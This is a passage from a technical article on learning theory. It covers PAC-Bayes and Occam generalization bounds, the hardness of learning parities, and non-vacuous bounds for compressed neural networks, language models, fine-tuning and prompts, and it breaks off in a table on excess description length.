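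The shift alone doesn't produce a good predictor. A Brownian path has an average squared value of ½, so functions drawn from the shifted distribution would have an average squared error of ½, no better than always predicting zero. The posterior also has to be narrower than the prior, which can be done by restricting the prior to functions within ε of the target. The KL divergence from the prior is then minus the logarithm of those functions' prior probability. Van der Vaart and van Zanten's lemmas show that this is at most ½‖f‖² plus a "small-ball" term, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random path is within ε of zero. The small-ball term is the same for every target. If ε is a root-mean-square distance of 0.1, it is about 14 nats for Brownian motion, so the KL divergence is at most 24 nats for one wave and 1,001 nats for ten.

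As ε shrinks, this term grows as 1/ε², whereas the metric entropy of functions with an energy of at most 1 grows only as 1/ε. Brownian paths are rougher than any function with finite energy, so confining them takes more information, which slows learning. Van der Vaart and van Zanten's conditions require both parts of the complexity to be at most about nε², which here gives a squared error of about n^(−1/2). The best rate for targets with one derivative is n^(−2/3). Halving the squared error takes four times as much data with the Brownian prior and about 2.8 times as much at the best rate.

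### From noisy weights to a Lipschitz constant

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro used PAC-Bayes in 2017 to derive a bound for neural networks that depends on the norms of their weight matrices. In the proof, as Yi and colleagues describe it, the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero, and the posterior is a Gaussian of the same width σ centred at the trained weights w. The divergence between them is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), which shrinks as σ grows, so the proof uses the largest σ that the network can tolerate.

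The limit on σ comes from the margin γ, the amount by which the score for the correct category must exceed every other score. With probability at least one half, the noise must change every score by less than γ/4. The proof can then give a bound for the trained network itself, without noise:

R(w) ≤ r_γ(w) + 4√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1)),

where r_γ(w) is the share of training examples on which the margin is γ or less.

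The largest safe σ is roughly inversely proportional to the product of the layers' spectral norms, and this product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A network whose output can change quickly with its input therefore has a larger divergence from the prior. Because σ depends on the trained weights, the proof applies the bound to a grid of possible values of σ and splits δ among them.

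If we double the weights in the last layer, the product of the norms doubles, but so do the margins. The final bound depends on their ratio, so it stays the same and doesn't penalise a network just for having large outputs. Yi and colleagues improve the derivation by allowing more noise in directions that affect the output less.

### How many weight settings compute nearly the same function?

Głuch and Urbanke apply the same reasoning to the target g. Their complexity measure is χ(g, ε²) = −ln P(A), where A is the set of weights that compute g to within a mean squared error of ε². A learner that knew g could use the prior restricted to A as its posterior, and its KL divergence from the prior would be exactly χ. They show that a Gibbs posterior, which doesn't require knowing g, has nearly the same guarantee.

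They assume that each label is g(x) plus normal noise with variance v. Let T(w) be the total squared error on the training set divided by 2τ, where τ is a temperature. The Gibbs posterior is proportional to P(w)e^(−T(w)), and its divergence from the prior is

KL(Q‖P) = −ln E_P[e^(−T)] − E_Q[T].

Now set ε² = βv for some β between 0 and 1. The functions in A have an expected squared error of at most (1 + β)v on noisy labels. If we count only the contribution of A to E_P[e^(−T)], the first term averages at most χ(g, βv) + n(1 + β)v/(2τ). The proof chooses τ so that the posterior's expected training error is exactly (1 + β)v. The second term then averages −n(1 + β)v/(2τ), which cancels the extra part and leaves χ. Putting this into a PAC-Bayes bound gives

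E[R(Q)] ≤ (1 + β)v + C√(χ(g, βv) / (2n)),

where the proof caps the loss on each example at C. For example, with v = 0.01, β = 1, C = 1, 10,000 examples and a complexity of 30 nats, the limit is 0.059. Unlike most of the earlier bounds, it holds on average over training sets and not with a stated confidence.

In a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, a target with c bends has a complexity of up to (2c + 1) ln(1/ε) when ε is very small. The 2c + 1 comes from fixing the position and size of each bend and one constant. Unused units add little complexity. In Głuch and Urbanke's prior, the position of each unit's bend is uniform between 0 and M, while the inputs lie between 0 and 1. A unit with a bend above 1 outputs zero for every input, so its weights can take any value. If M equals the number of units, all the unused bends fall above 1 with probability about 1/e, which adds about one nat to the complexity,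 however wide the network is.

With three bends and ε = 0.01, the leading term is between 6 and 32 nats. For a model that adds up 100 fixed polynomials, the same term is 460 nats whatever the target.

When ε is larger, the complexity depends mainly on the sizes of the bends. A single bend of size a has a complexity of at least |a|/(3σ²), where σ² is the prior variance of the weights. Głuch and Urbanke suggest setting this variance to one over the number of units. The lower bound for a bend of size 1 is then about 333 nats in a network of 1,000 units and ten times that in a network of 10,000. This may explain why a given network learns gently bending targets more easily, but it doesn't explain why making a network wider does so little harm.

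The result for linear models depends on the prior. Głuch and Urbanke give the coefficients of the 100 polynomials independent normal priors with equal variances. This prior is the same in every direction, so a constant function is exactly as complex as a polynomial of degree 99 with the same mean square. If coefficient j had variance μⱼ instead, the model would be a Gaussian process, and the complexity of shifting it to a target with coefficients aⱼ would be ½Σaⱼ²/μⱼ. Smaller variances for higher degrees would then make smooth targets less complex. The difference between linear models and neural networks is therefore partly due to their priors, although the limit for very small ε would still be 100 ln(1/ε).

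Depth can bring the measure closer to description length. Suppose a target function repeats a pattern of 100 bends 100 times. A network with one hidden layer has to specify all 10,000 bends, and the leading term is at least 4,000 ln(1/ε). A network with three hidden layers can reuse the pattern, so it only has to specify on the order of 200 numbers.

### Do random networks favour short descriptions?

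For small problems, researchers can estimate the prior probability of a function by drawing random weights and counting how often each function appears. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues did this in 2018 for networks that compute functions of seven bits. Each function is a table of 128 labels, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible tables. They measured the complexity K of a table with a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which looks for repeated patterns as file compressors do. The probability of a function fell exponentially as K increased.

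That didn't prove that the preference for simple functions caused good predictions, because the researchers couldn't vary that preference much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it by changing the standard deviation of the random initial weights in ten-layer networks with tanh activations. At a standard deviation of 1, the networks strongly favoured simple functions. At 8, in what physicists call the chaotic regime, the preference was weaker.

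Both kinds of network trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and were then tested on the other 64. The networks with the stronger preference predicted simple targets much better. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random from all the functions fitting the training data did no better than chance.

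Even in the chaotic networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But most of the functions drawn were still complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. At a standard deviation of 1, by contrast, the probability of each function fell roughly as 2^(−K). This cancelled the growth in the number of functions, so all levels of complexity were about equally likely.

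The cancellation also affected how much a limit on complexity helped. Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a maximum K. As they raised the maximum beyond the target's complexity, the learner that picked at random made steadily more errors, but the error of the network with the strong preference barely changed.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), relates these results to PAC-Bayes. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all n training labels. The risk is at most about −ln P(S)/n. With n = 64, if every table is equally likely, P(S) is 2^(−64) and the bound is 0.69, which is vacuous. If the prior favours the target enough to raise P(S) to 2^(−16), the bound is 0.17.

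The researchers also predicted how complex the learned functions would be, using the prior and the errors of functions close to the target. Their predictions followed the main trends in networks trained by gradient descent, which suggests that much of the preference was already in the random weights. On handwritten digits and small photographs, networks whose initial weights had a larger standard deviation again made worse predictions, but these problems were too large for the full calculation.

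The experiments don't show which kind of simplicity matters, because the two measures often rise together. Constant functions have simple tables and zero sensitivity, while random functions of seven bits have complicated tables and an average sensitivity of 3.5. Parity is an exception, since its table follows a simple rule but its sensitivity is as high as possible. The relation that Mingard and colleagues cite is also only an upper limit on probability, so it implies that complex functions are rare, but a particular simple function may be rare too.

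### The cost of finding a parity

Parity is also difficult because of the time a learner takes to find it, which neither bits nor smoothness measures. Although 105 examples are enough to identify a parity of 100 bits, that number doesn't indicate how long the search takes.

With noiseless labels, the right algorithm finds the subset quickly. Each example gives an equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which bits belong to the subset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that solving these equations gives the subset in polynomial time. With 100 unknowns, the standard method takes roughly a million elementary steps.

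Gradient descent instead uses averages over many examples. The gradient depends on the target only through its correlations with functions that the network determines. When all inputs are equally likely, different parities have zero correlation, and the squared correlations between any ±1 function and all 2¹⁰⁰ parities add up to 1. A typical correlation is therefore about 2^(−50), or 10^(−15). This makes the gradient almost the same whichever parity is the target, and a little noise hides the difference.

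A theorem makes this precise for statistical-query algorithms, which receive only averages over the data, with limited accuracy. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, any such algorithm that learns arbitrary parities needs exponentially many queries or exponentially accurate answers. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) notes that the theorem covers gradient descent with added noise, but not stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time. Like the equation solver, that method uses individual examples rather than averages, so the barrier depends on the training method as well as the function.

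Parities of only a few bits are easier to learn. For a parity of k out of d bits, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that standard fully connected networks need at least about d^(k−1) gradient steps when k is 2 or more. Researchers have proved this under certain assumptions, including for noisy gradient descent on the whole distribution. A variant of stochastic gradient descent comes close to the limit, using few steps but about d^(k−1) examples in each. The table compares the conjectured number of steps, ignoring constants, with the Occam bound for d = 100, 5 per cent error and δ = 0.05.

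| Bits in the parity | Bits to name the subset | Examples from the Occam bound | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 300 | 10⁴ |
| 5 | 26 | 420 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 44 | 670 | 10¹⁸ |

Going from three bits to ten roughly doubles the number of examples but multiplies the number of steps by 10¹⁴. Average sensitivity rises only from 3 to 10, so it doesn't reflect the increase in steps either.

Training can also make progress before a network's performance improves. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes earlier work in which gradient descent gradually strengthened a network's response to the bits that determine the parity during a long plateau. That work proved that networks can learn such parities in polynomial time, with a width that doesn't depend on the total number of bits.

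Parity can be hard to learn even when bad local minima aren't the obstacle. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a model that computes the parity of n bits with a tree of n − 1 small units, each of which finds the parity of two inputs. It proves that no spurious local minimum of the kind it considers blocks the way to the solution. But at one point, where the model has "halfway" learned parity, moving a small distance t along any downhill path reduces the loss only in proportion to t^(n/2) or a higher power of t. For 100 bits and t = 0.1, t^(n/2) is 10^(−50).

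The equation solver also fails when labels are noisy, because a few wrong equations spoil the solution. The number of examples needed stays small. If one label in ten is wrong and all inputs are equally likely, about 900 examples identify the parity of 100 bits with 95 per cent confidence, because the correct subset disagrees with far fewer labels than any other. But an exhaustive search for that subset would have to test 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. *From Approximation to Emergence* cites a faster method, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

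Description length, by design, doesn't measure how long it takes to find a function. Pinon and colleagues deliberately ignored the time needed to find the shortest function when they compared languages. Goldberg and colleagues argue that a theory of efficient learning needs descriptions with a limit on running time and an account of how hard they are to find. A time limit on the program alone wouldn't explain why parity is hard to find, because parity has a short program that runs quickly.

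An extreme case from cryptography is a function that encrypts its input with a secret 128-bit key and returns one bit of the result. Someone who knows the cipher needs only the key to describe the function. By the Occam bound, about 1,830 examples would be enough for a 5 per cent error if the learner could try every key. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing, whether or not it uses gradient descent.

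## How tight are the bounds for real neural networks?

For small image datasets, researchers can now prove bounds on risk that are within a few percentage points of a network's test error. For language models, they can prove bounds on the loss that are far below the loss from guessing. But most of these bounds apply to a noisy, compressed or retrained version of the network people would normally use, and rarely to the network itself. Testing on held-out examples also usually gives a tighter bound.

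### Optimised posteriors and compressed weights

A network with a million 32-bit weights had an Occam bound of 13.6. Researchers have found two ways to get such bounds below the error rate of random guessing.

One way to tighten the bound is to optimise the posterior. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy trained a Gaussian distribution over a network's weights to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. As in Hinton and van Camp's method, weights that hardly affect the predictions could stay noisy. The bound was non-vacuous even though the network had many more weights than training examples. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues developed the method further in 2021.

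The other is to compress the weights and use an Occam bound. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2019 for classifiers trained on ImageNet. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues made the descriptions much shorter by restricting training to a small random subspace. The weights are

w = w₀ + Av,

where w₀ is the starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and v is a short list of numbers. The sender and receiver can both generate A from a shared random seed, so the sender only has to transmit v, rounded to a few possible values. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues combined this method with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a product of two small matrices to each large weight matrix, and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models.

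### Priors trained on part of the data

Random starting weights make a poor prior, because training usually has to move them a long way. A learner can do better by training a network on part of the data, centring the prior on the resulting weights and computing the bound on the rest of the data. The same method works for compression, because the description then has to cover only the changes made after this first round of training. However, it leaves fewer examples for the bound.

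Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, used both methods on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR10's photographs. They first trained each network on 20 to 70 per cent of the training data. The table gives averages over five runs, and the limits hold with 99 per cent confidence.

| Dataset | Method | Complexity after the first stage | Test error | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
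| MNIST | Optimised posterior | 4.68 nats | 0.82% | 2.28% |
| MNIST | Compressed weights | About 320 bits | 0.89% | 2.45% |
| CIFAR10 | Optimised posterior | 1.62 nats | 11.33% | 14.04% |
| CIFAR10 | Compressed weights | About 240 bits | 14.95% | 20.15% |

We can roughly reproduce the limit for the compressed MNIST network. About 34,600 images were left for the bound. Converting 320 bits to 222 nats, adding ln(1/δ), or 4.6 nats, and dividing by the number of images gives 0.0066 nats per image. If the network misclassifies 0.9 per cent of these images, the kl form of the Occam bound limits its risk to about 2.4 per cent.

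These complexities are tiny because most of the learning happened in the first stage. For the optimised posterior on CIFAR10, KL(Q‖P) is only 1.62 nats, while the confidence term ln(2√n/δ) is about 10. When Bazinet and colleagues tuned the compressed CIFAR10 network, the best bound came from a very short description that barely improved on the first stage, if at all. A bound like this is close to an ordinary test on held-out data. It is a valid guarantee for the final network, but it doesn't measure how much information the network learned from the whole dataset.

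The guarantee for an optimised posterior covers only a predictor that draws its weights at random from that posterior, and the guarantee for compressed weights covers only the single compressed network, so neither applies to the original trained network.

### Certifying an ordinary network through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues also found a way to extend these guarantees to a network trained in the usual way. Let f be that network and h a surrogate, meaning a simpler network that already has a good bound. Whenever f makes an error, either h makes an error too or the two networks disagree. Therefore

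R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr(f and h disagree).

Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels. If the networks disagree on k of m inputs, the exact binomial distribution gives an upper limit on the probability of disagreement. The result holds for any f, regardless of its architecture, training or complexity.

The table gives the bounds for an ordinary MNIST network with a test error of 0.50 per cent and an ordinary CIFAR10 network with a test error of 5.84 per cent.

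| Source of the bound | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Surrogate with an optimised posterior | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Existing bound based on dividing up the input space | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Existing bound based on the norms of the weights | 3.14 × 10⁸% | 3.80 × 10²¹% |

The surrogate bounds are much looser on CIFAR10, partly because f is much more accurate than its surrogates. The compressed surrogate misclassifies about 15 per cent of test images and f about 6 per cent, so they must disagree on at least 9 per cent. The bound counts every disagreement as an error by f, even when f is right.

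Bazinet and colleagues trained the best surrogate on a random subset of the examples and tested it on the others, which requires no complexity measure. If labels are available for the new inputs, testing f directly is better still. An error rate of 0.5 per cent on about 10,800 labelled images, the number in their MNIST disagreement set, would give an upper limit of about 0.7 per cent. Surrogates are therefore most useful when there are many unlabelled inputs but few labels.

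Other surrogates were trained to imitate two small language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Each surrogate's trained part took about two kilobytes. The surrogates were trained on the same unlabelled reviews used to measure disagreement, so the description length had to appear in the bound twice. The loss in these experiments was always below 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152 and the test loss was 0.010.

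### Why documents are too few

Language models that generate text learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so we can't treat them as independent examples. We could treat each document as one example, but modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*).

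Suppose a model has 20 training tokens per parameter and each document contains 2,000 tokens, so there are 100 parameters per document. At 3 bits per parameter, describing the model takes 300 bits, or 208 nats, per document. The Occam bound then limits the gap to √(208/2), or about ten, times the full range of the loss. The 2024 bound from Lotfi and colleagues avoided this problem by compressing the model more than a hundredfold, but Finzi and colleagues note that the compression severely damaged the model's performance.

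Later in 2024, Lotfi and colleagues bounded a different quantity, the tokenwise risk. This is the model's expected loss in predicting the next token, averaged over all D positions in the training text. At each position, the earlier tokens stay as they are, and the next token is drawn again from the true distribution of tokens that could follow them.

For a model fixed in advance, let ℓₖ be the loss on token k and eₖ its expected value given the earlier tokens. The difference dₖ = eₖ − ℓₖ has an average of zero given everything that came before it, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. The running total of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games. If the loss has range Δ, Hoeffding's inequality applies to one token at a time, starting with the last, and gives

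E[exp(t(d₁ + … + d_D))] ≤ exp(Dt²Δ²/8).

This is Azuma's inequality, and it has the same form as the inequality for D independent examples. The rest of the Occam proof carries over, so the tokenwise gap is at most

Δ√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2D)),

where L is the model's description length in bits. In the example, the description now takes 0.104 nats per token, and the square root is 0.23 instead of 10.

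The guarantee covers less than the document bound because it applies only to new next tokens after contexts from the training text, not to new documents or long passages that the model writes itself. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that a model with low tokenwise risk should also predict whole new sequences well, but their theorem doesn't prove this.

### A language model bound, term by term

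Finzi and colleagues improved the tokenwise bound for "compute-optimal" models. For a given amount of computation, a model reaches the lowest loss with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Let N be the number of parameters, b the number of bits per parameter after rounding, and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The complexity per token is

C = (N/D) b ln 2 + a negligible term,

and with probability at least 1 − δ, the tokenwise gap is at most

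C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + G.

The terms come from the following steps.

- C ln V is the cost of describing the weights. Since ln V is the loss from guessing uniformly, it stands in for the range of the loss.
- Σ√C depends on how much the loss varies from token to token. Finzi and colleagues replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes this variation into account, so the largest term is proportional to C and not to √C. The true variance is unknown, so they compare each loss with its expected value under the model's own predictions. The variation Σ is at most twice the root-mean-square difference, and their exact formula gives a value about five times smaller.
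- √(2C) is the cost of smoothing. Mixing the predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary puts an upper limit on the log loss but makes the predictions slightly worse.
- G is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights.

In the paper's example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each weight takes 3 bits and there are 20 tokens per parameter. C is then 3 × 0.693/20, or 0.104. Σ and G are assumed to be about 0.1 each.

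| Term | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Describing the weights, C ln V | 1.12 |
| Variation in the loss, Σ√C | 0.03 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.46 |
| Rounding, G | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.71 |

(Finzi and colleagues round some terms up and get about 1.8.) Azuma's inequality would have given at least 2.5 nats instead of 1.12. The training loss in such a model is about 2 nats per token, so the bound on the risk is about 3.7 nats. A loss of 3.7 nats is equivalent to guessing among 41 equally likely tokens, compared with about seven for the training loss and 50,000 for uniform guessing. The bound is clearly non-vacuous, but uniform guessing is easy to beat, since even a model that used only word frequencies would do better.

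The evaluation used Pythia checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, with weights rounded to 4 bits. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, was excluded because rounding damaged it too much. For the others, the bound improved with size. According to a fitted curve, Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 6.9 billion, and the rounding error and training loss fell too. But with a fixed 4 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the description and smoothing terms total about 2.0 nats at any model size.

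The guarantee covers the rounded and smoothed model. In the 3-bit example, smoothing gives about 9 per cent of the probability to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which nobody would do in practice.

To make the complexity itself fall with size, Finzi and colleagues also estimated it from the remainder of a prequential code, which is the code's length minus the final model's loss on the data. This estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. It was larger than the length of the 4-bit description for all the Pythia models, but the paper's curves suggest it would become smaller between 20 and 30 billion parameters. However, the estimate is heuristic, so it doesn't give a rigorous bound.

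### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a code that solves this problem. A full prequential code can reproduce the trained model, but it also has to reproduce the exact training text. At 2 nats per token and 20 tokens per parameter, that takes about 58 bits per parameter, more than storing the weights at full precision. Most of those bits record which of many plausible texts happened to be in the training set, though another sample from the same source would have trained the model about as well.

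A requential code therefore trains a "student" model on text that the student generates, and a "teacher" model trained on real text chooses which samples to use. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained student and a shared random seed. They then repeat these steps:

1. The student generates a numbered list of proposals, each a whole batch of training text. Both sides can produce the same list from the seed.
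2. The sender uses the teacher to choose a proposal, with a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The sender transmits the number of that proposal.
4. Both sides train their student on the chosen batch, so their copies remain identical.

The receiver ends up with the trained student without ever having the teacher or the real text.

The cost depends on how much the two models differ. If they are identical, the first proposal will do. Suppose instead that the teacher's distribution is the student's distribution restricted to batches with some property, and that one proposal in 1,000 has this property. The sender transmits the number of the first suitable proposal, which takes about log₂ 1,000, or 10, bits. That is also the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, even though writing out the batch itself might take millions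 of bits. In general, a step costs on average at most

KL(teacher‖student) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(teacher‖student)) + 5.21 bits.

For large batches the divergence dominates, so the description length of the student is approximately the sum of the divergences over training.

A good teacher must be better than the student but not too different from it. Qiu and colleagues gave the teacher the same architecture and starting weights as the student, and averaged the teacher's weights over recent training steps to remove noise that the student would otherwise have to copy. They also periodically paused the student, reset the teacher to the student's weights, and trained the teacher on real text until it regained its earlier loss. This usually made the teacher more similar to the student.

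An Occam bound only requires that the code exist, even if nobody could transmit a large model this way in practice. At one bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, a batch of 524,288 tokens takes about 26,000 bits to encode, and the sender would have to search through roughly 2^26,000 proposals. Qiu and colleagues instead drew each batch directly from the teacher, which gives a student with the same distribution as sending the code would, and added up the divergences to get the code length. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They proved that the actual code length would be close to the reported one. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimated a difference of less than 1 per cent, with 99 per cent probability.

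Qiu and colleagues put the length of the requential code, about one bit per parameter, into Finzi and colleagues' bound. They compared the result with the bound for an ordinary model if its weights could be rounded to 4 bits each without increasing the loss. For compute-optimal models, the requential bound was tighter. As of July 2026, they described it as the best guarantee for language models with around a billion parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000, reducing the description from four bits per parameter to one would lower the description and smoothing terms from 2.0 nats to 0.64.

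The bound also tightens with scale. Except in the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size, both for web text and for images treated as sequences of pixels. If this continued, the bound on the gap would approach zero. On text coded one character at a time, the bound on the gap was 0.26 nats for a compute-optimal model with 247 million parameters. With this text fixed at 2 billion characters, increasing the model from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters lowered the bound on the risk from 1.51 to 1.38 nats. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters would give a risk of 4.56 nats.

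When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code length rose. The bound was lowest after about one pass through the data. A description based on the number of weights would have stayed the same length.

The guarantee covers the smoothed student, not the teacher. The student is a real model with a loss close to the teacher's, but training on real text in the usual way produces only the teacher. The guarantee is also still restricted to tokenwise risk.

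### Bounds for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a trained model to suit a particular task. If the base model was fixed before anyone drew the task's examples, we only need to describe the change. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to bound the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning. During this training, the model writes answers, a program checks them, and the successful answers become more likely.

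The model's answers are partly random, so the proof has to account for that randomness as well as the choice of questions. We can sample a token by adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution to each token's score and picking the token with the highest total, which gives every token exactly its usual probability. The answer is then a fixed function of the question and the noise, so the Occam proof applies if we treat each question and its noise as a single random example.

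Zhu and colleagues trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, with few restrictions on how its weights could change. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher on the student's own answers. They let only 16 numbers change in each of the student's 249 modules, or 3,984 in total, and rounded each number to one of five values after training. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size does not loosen it.

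With m training questions and 64 answers to each, the student's expected accuracy is, with 95 per cent confidence, no further below its measured accuracy than

(1 + 1/√64)√((L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln 60)/(2m)) + √(ln 60/(2 × 4,096)).

L is the length, in bits, of the description of the change. The 2 ln L term accounts for making that description self-delimiting, and the last term accounts for measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training questions. The table applies the formula to each of the four tasks.

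| Task | Training questions | Description (bits) | Allowance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This agrees with Zhu and colleagues, who report guaranteed accuracy 6 to 11 points below measured accuracy. The guarantees are 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy, so the training must have taught the model something that carries over to new questions. Some of the improvement on database queries may come from learning the required format, because the task accepts only answers in a particular layout and the base model's accuracy was about 5 per cent.

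Training the small set of numbers directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gave a guaranteed accuracy 15 points lower on average. The students kept between 84 and 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy, but the guarantee doesn't cover the teachers.

The bound also applies only to new questions from the same distribution as the training questions. For other kinds of questions, Zhu and colleagues used labelled examples of the new task as an ordinary test set, so the resulting bound didn't depend on description length. Even on the original task, a test set would have given a tighter bound. If they had held 4,096 questions out of training, the allowance would have been about 2 percentage points. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) also concedes that a test set would be tighter than its bound for two frozen language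 models, which counts active internal features instead of weights.

The base model may also violate the theorem's assumption that the prior is independent of the training data. Much of that data came from public datasets that were available before Qwen3.5's release in February 2026. If the base model had already learned from the same questions, the theorem would not strictly apply.

### Bounds for prompts

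A prompt can adapt a language model to a task without changing any weights. There are a huge number of possible prompts, but a language model can serve as the prior by assigning each one a probability. If a learner selects one prompt, KL(Q‖P) is minus the logarithm of that prompt's probability, so it is smaller for natural wording than for an unusual string of words. Akinwande and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. On image classification tasks with thousands of examples, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

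Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this kind of bound with only 150 to 300 examples. The task was to detect hate speech in online comments using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They made the prior more informative by first giving the language model a short, hand-written description of the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. The bound remains valid because the description doesn't depend on the examples.

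They then searched for a prompt that minimised the bound. The table compares the results, with the bounds recalculated as if every prompt had the same number of examples. These bounds hold with 90 per cent confidence.

| Prompt | Prior | Divergence (nats) | Test error | Limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written question | No description | 39.6 | 14.5% | 81.8% |
| The same question | Task description | 26.9 | 14.5% | 64.4% |
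| Long prompt, chosen for accuracy | Task description | 83.3 | 14.1% | 95.3% |
| "Is this hate speech?", chosen to minimise the bound | Task description | 17.4 | 11.2% | 46.8% |

The best bound is just below the error rate of a coin flip and about four times the test error. It applies to the frozen model with that prompt, on comments from the same source, and again assumes the model's earlier training didn't include the examples. The prompt chosen to minimise the bound had a lower test error than the one chosen for accuracy, but Madras and colleagues caution that the 95 per cent confidence intervals for all the test errors overlap. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that minimising the bound produces better prompts.

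## How many bits does a model absorb when it learns a task?

Bits can bound a model's error, and they can also measure a task's difficulty as the amount of information a particular learner needs before it predicts well. This amount depends heavily on what the learner has already learned, so an untrained network may need many bits for a task that a pretrained language model can learn with only a few.

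### Structure and memorisation

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain similar numbers of images in ten categories, but MNIST is much easier to learn. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, wanted a measure that captures this difference. They define the complexity of a task as the smallest value of

L(data | f) + β L(f),

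where L(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f and β is the price of one bit of description, as in the earlier analysis of overfitting. The function f must predict each label from its own input, without seeing the rest of the dataset. Otherwise, sorting a dataset so that all the negative examples came first would make any task look simple, because a code would only have to state how many examples had each label.

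The structure function gives the smallest L(data | f) for each limit on L(f). In the earlier example, the 1,000-bit rule that errs on 10 per cent of 60,000 labels reduces the bits needed for the labels from 60,000 to 28,100, so each bit of the rule saves about 32 bits of data. If the remaining errors are noise, the learner can only memorise them, and each bit added to the rule saves at most one bit of data.

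With random labels, a model can only memorise from the start. Achille and colleagues call this a complex memorisation task but a trivial learning task. The weight β on the model's description length separates the two. For any β above 1, the shortest weighted description treats random labels as random, while the 1,000-bit rule is worth including until β reaches about 32.

For neural networks, Achille and colleagues replace L(f) with KL(Q‖P) and average the log loss over Q. The resulting complexity depends on the prior, the network and the training algorithm as well as the data. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and β is above ½, adding β ln(1/δ) to the complexity in nats and dividing the sum by n(1 − 1/(2β)) gives a PAC-Bayes bound on the risk.

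### Surplus and excess description length

A learning curve provides a simpler measurement. The length of a prequential code is the total log loss on the labels, each predicted before the learner trains on it. Part of that loss arises because the learner is still learning the task, and the rest remains after it has learned. The measures below separate these two parts in different ways.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, let the user choose a tolerance ε, the log loss that counts as solving the task. The surplus description length is

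Σ max(0, R(fᵢ) − ε), for i = 1, 2, 3, …,

where R(fᵢ) is the expected log loss after training on i examples. The sum has no last term, but it stops growing once the learner's loss stays at or below ε. The full code length, by contrast, keeps growing for as long as the labels contain noise.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a version for a fixed training set of n examples. The excess description length is

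length of the prequential code − n × (test loss of the final model).

They also use a finite version of the surplus, which replaces the test loss with the lowest expected loss of any model in the class. That loss is usually unknown, whereas the excess can be computed from just a training log and a test set.

Suppose a learner sees 1,000 yes-or-no labels in four blocks of 250. Its final test loss is 0.2 bits per label, and the best achievable loss is 0.1.

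| Block | Bits per label | Code length | Above 0.2 per label | Above 0.1 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 250 | 200 | 225 |
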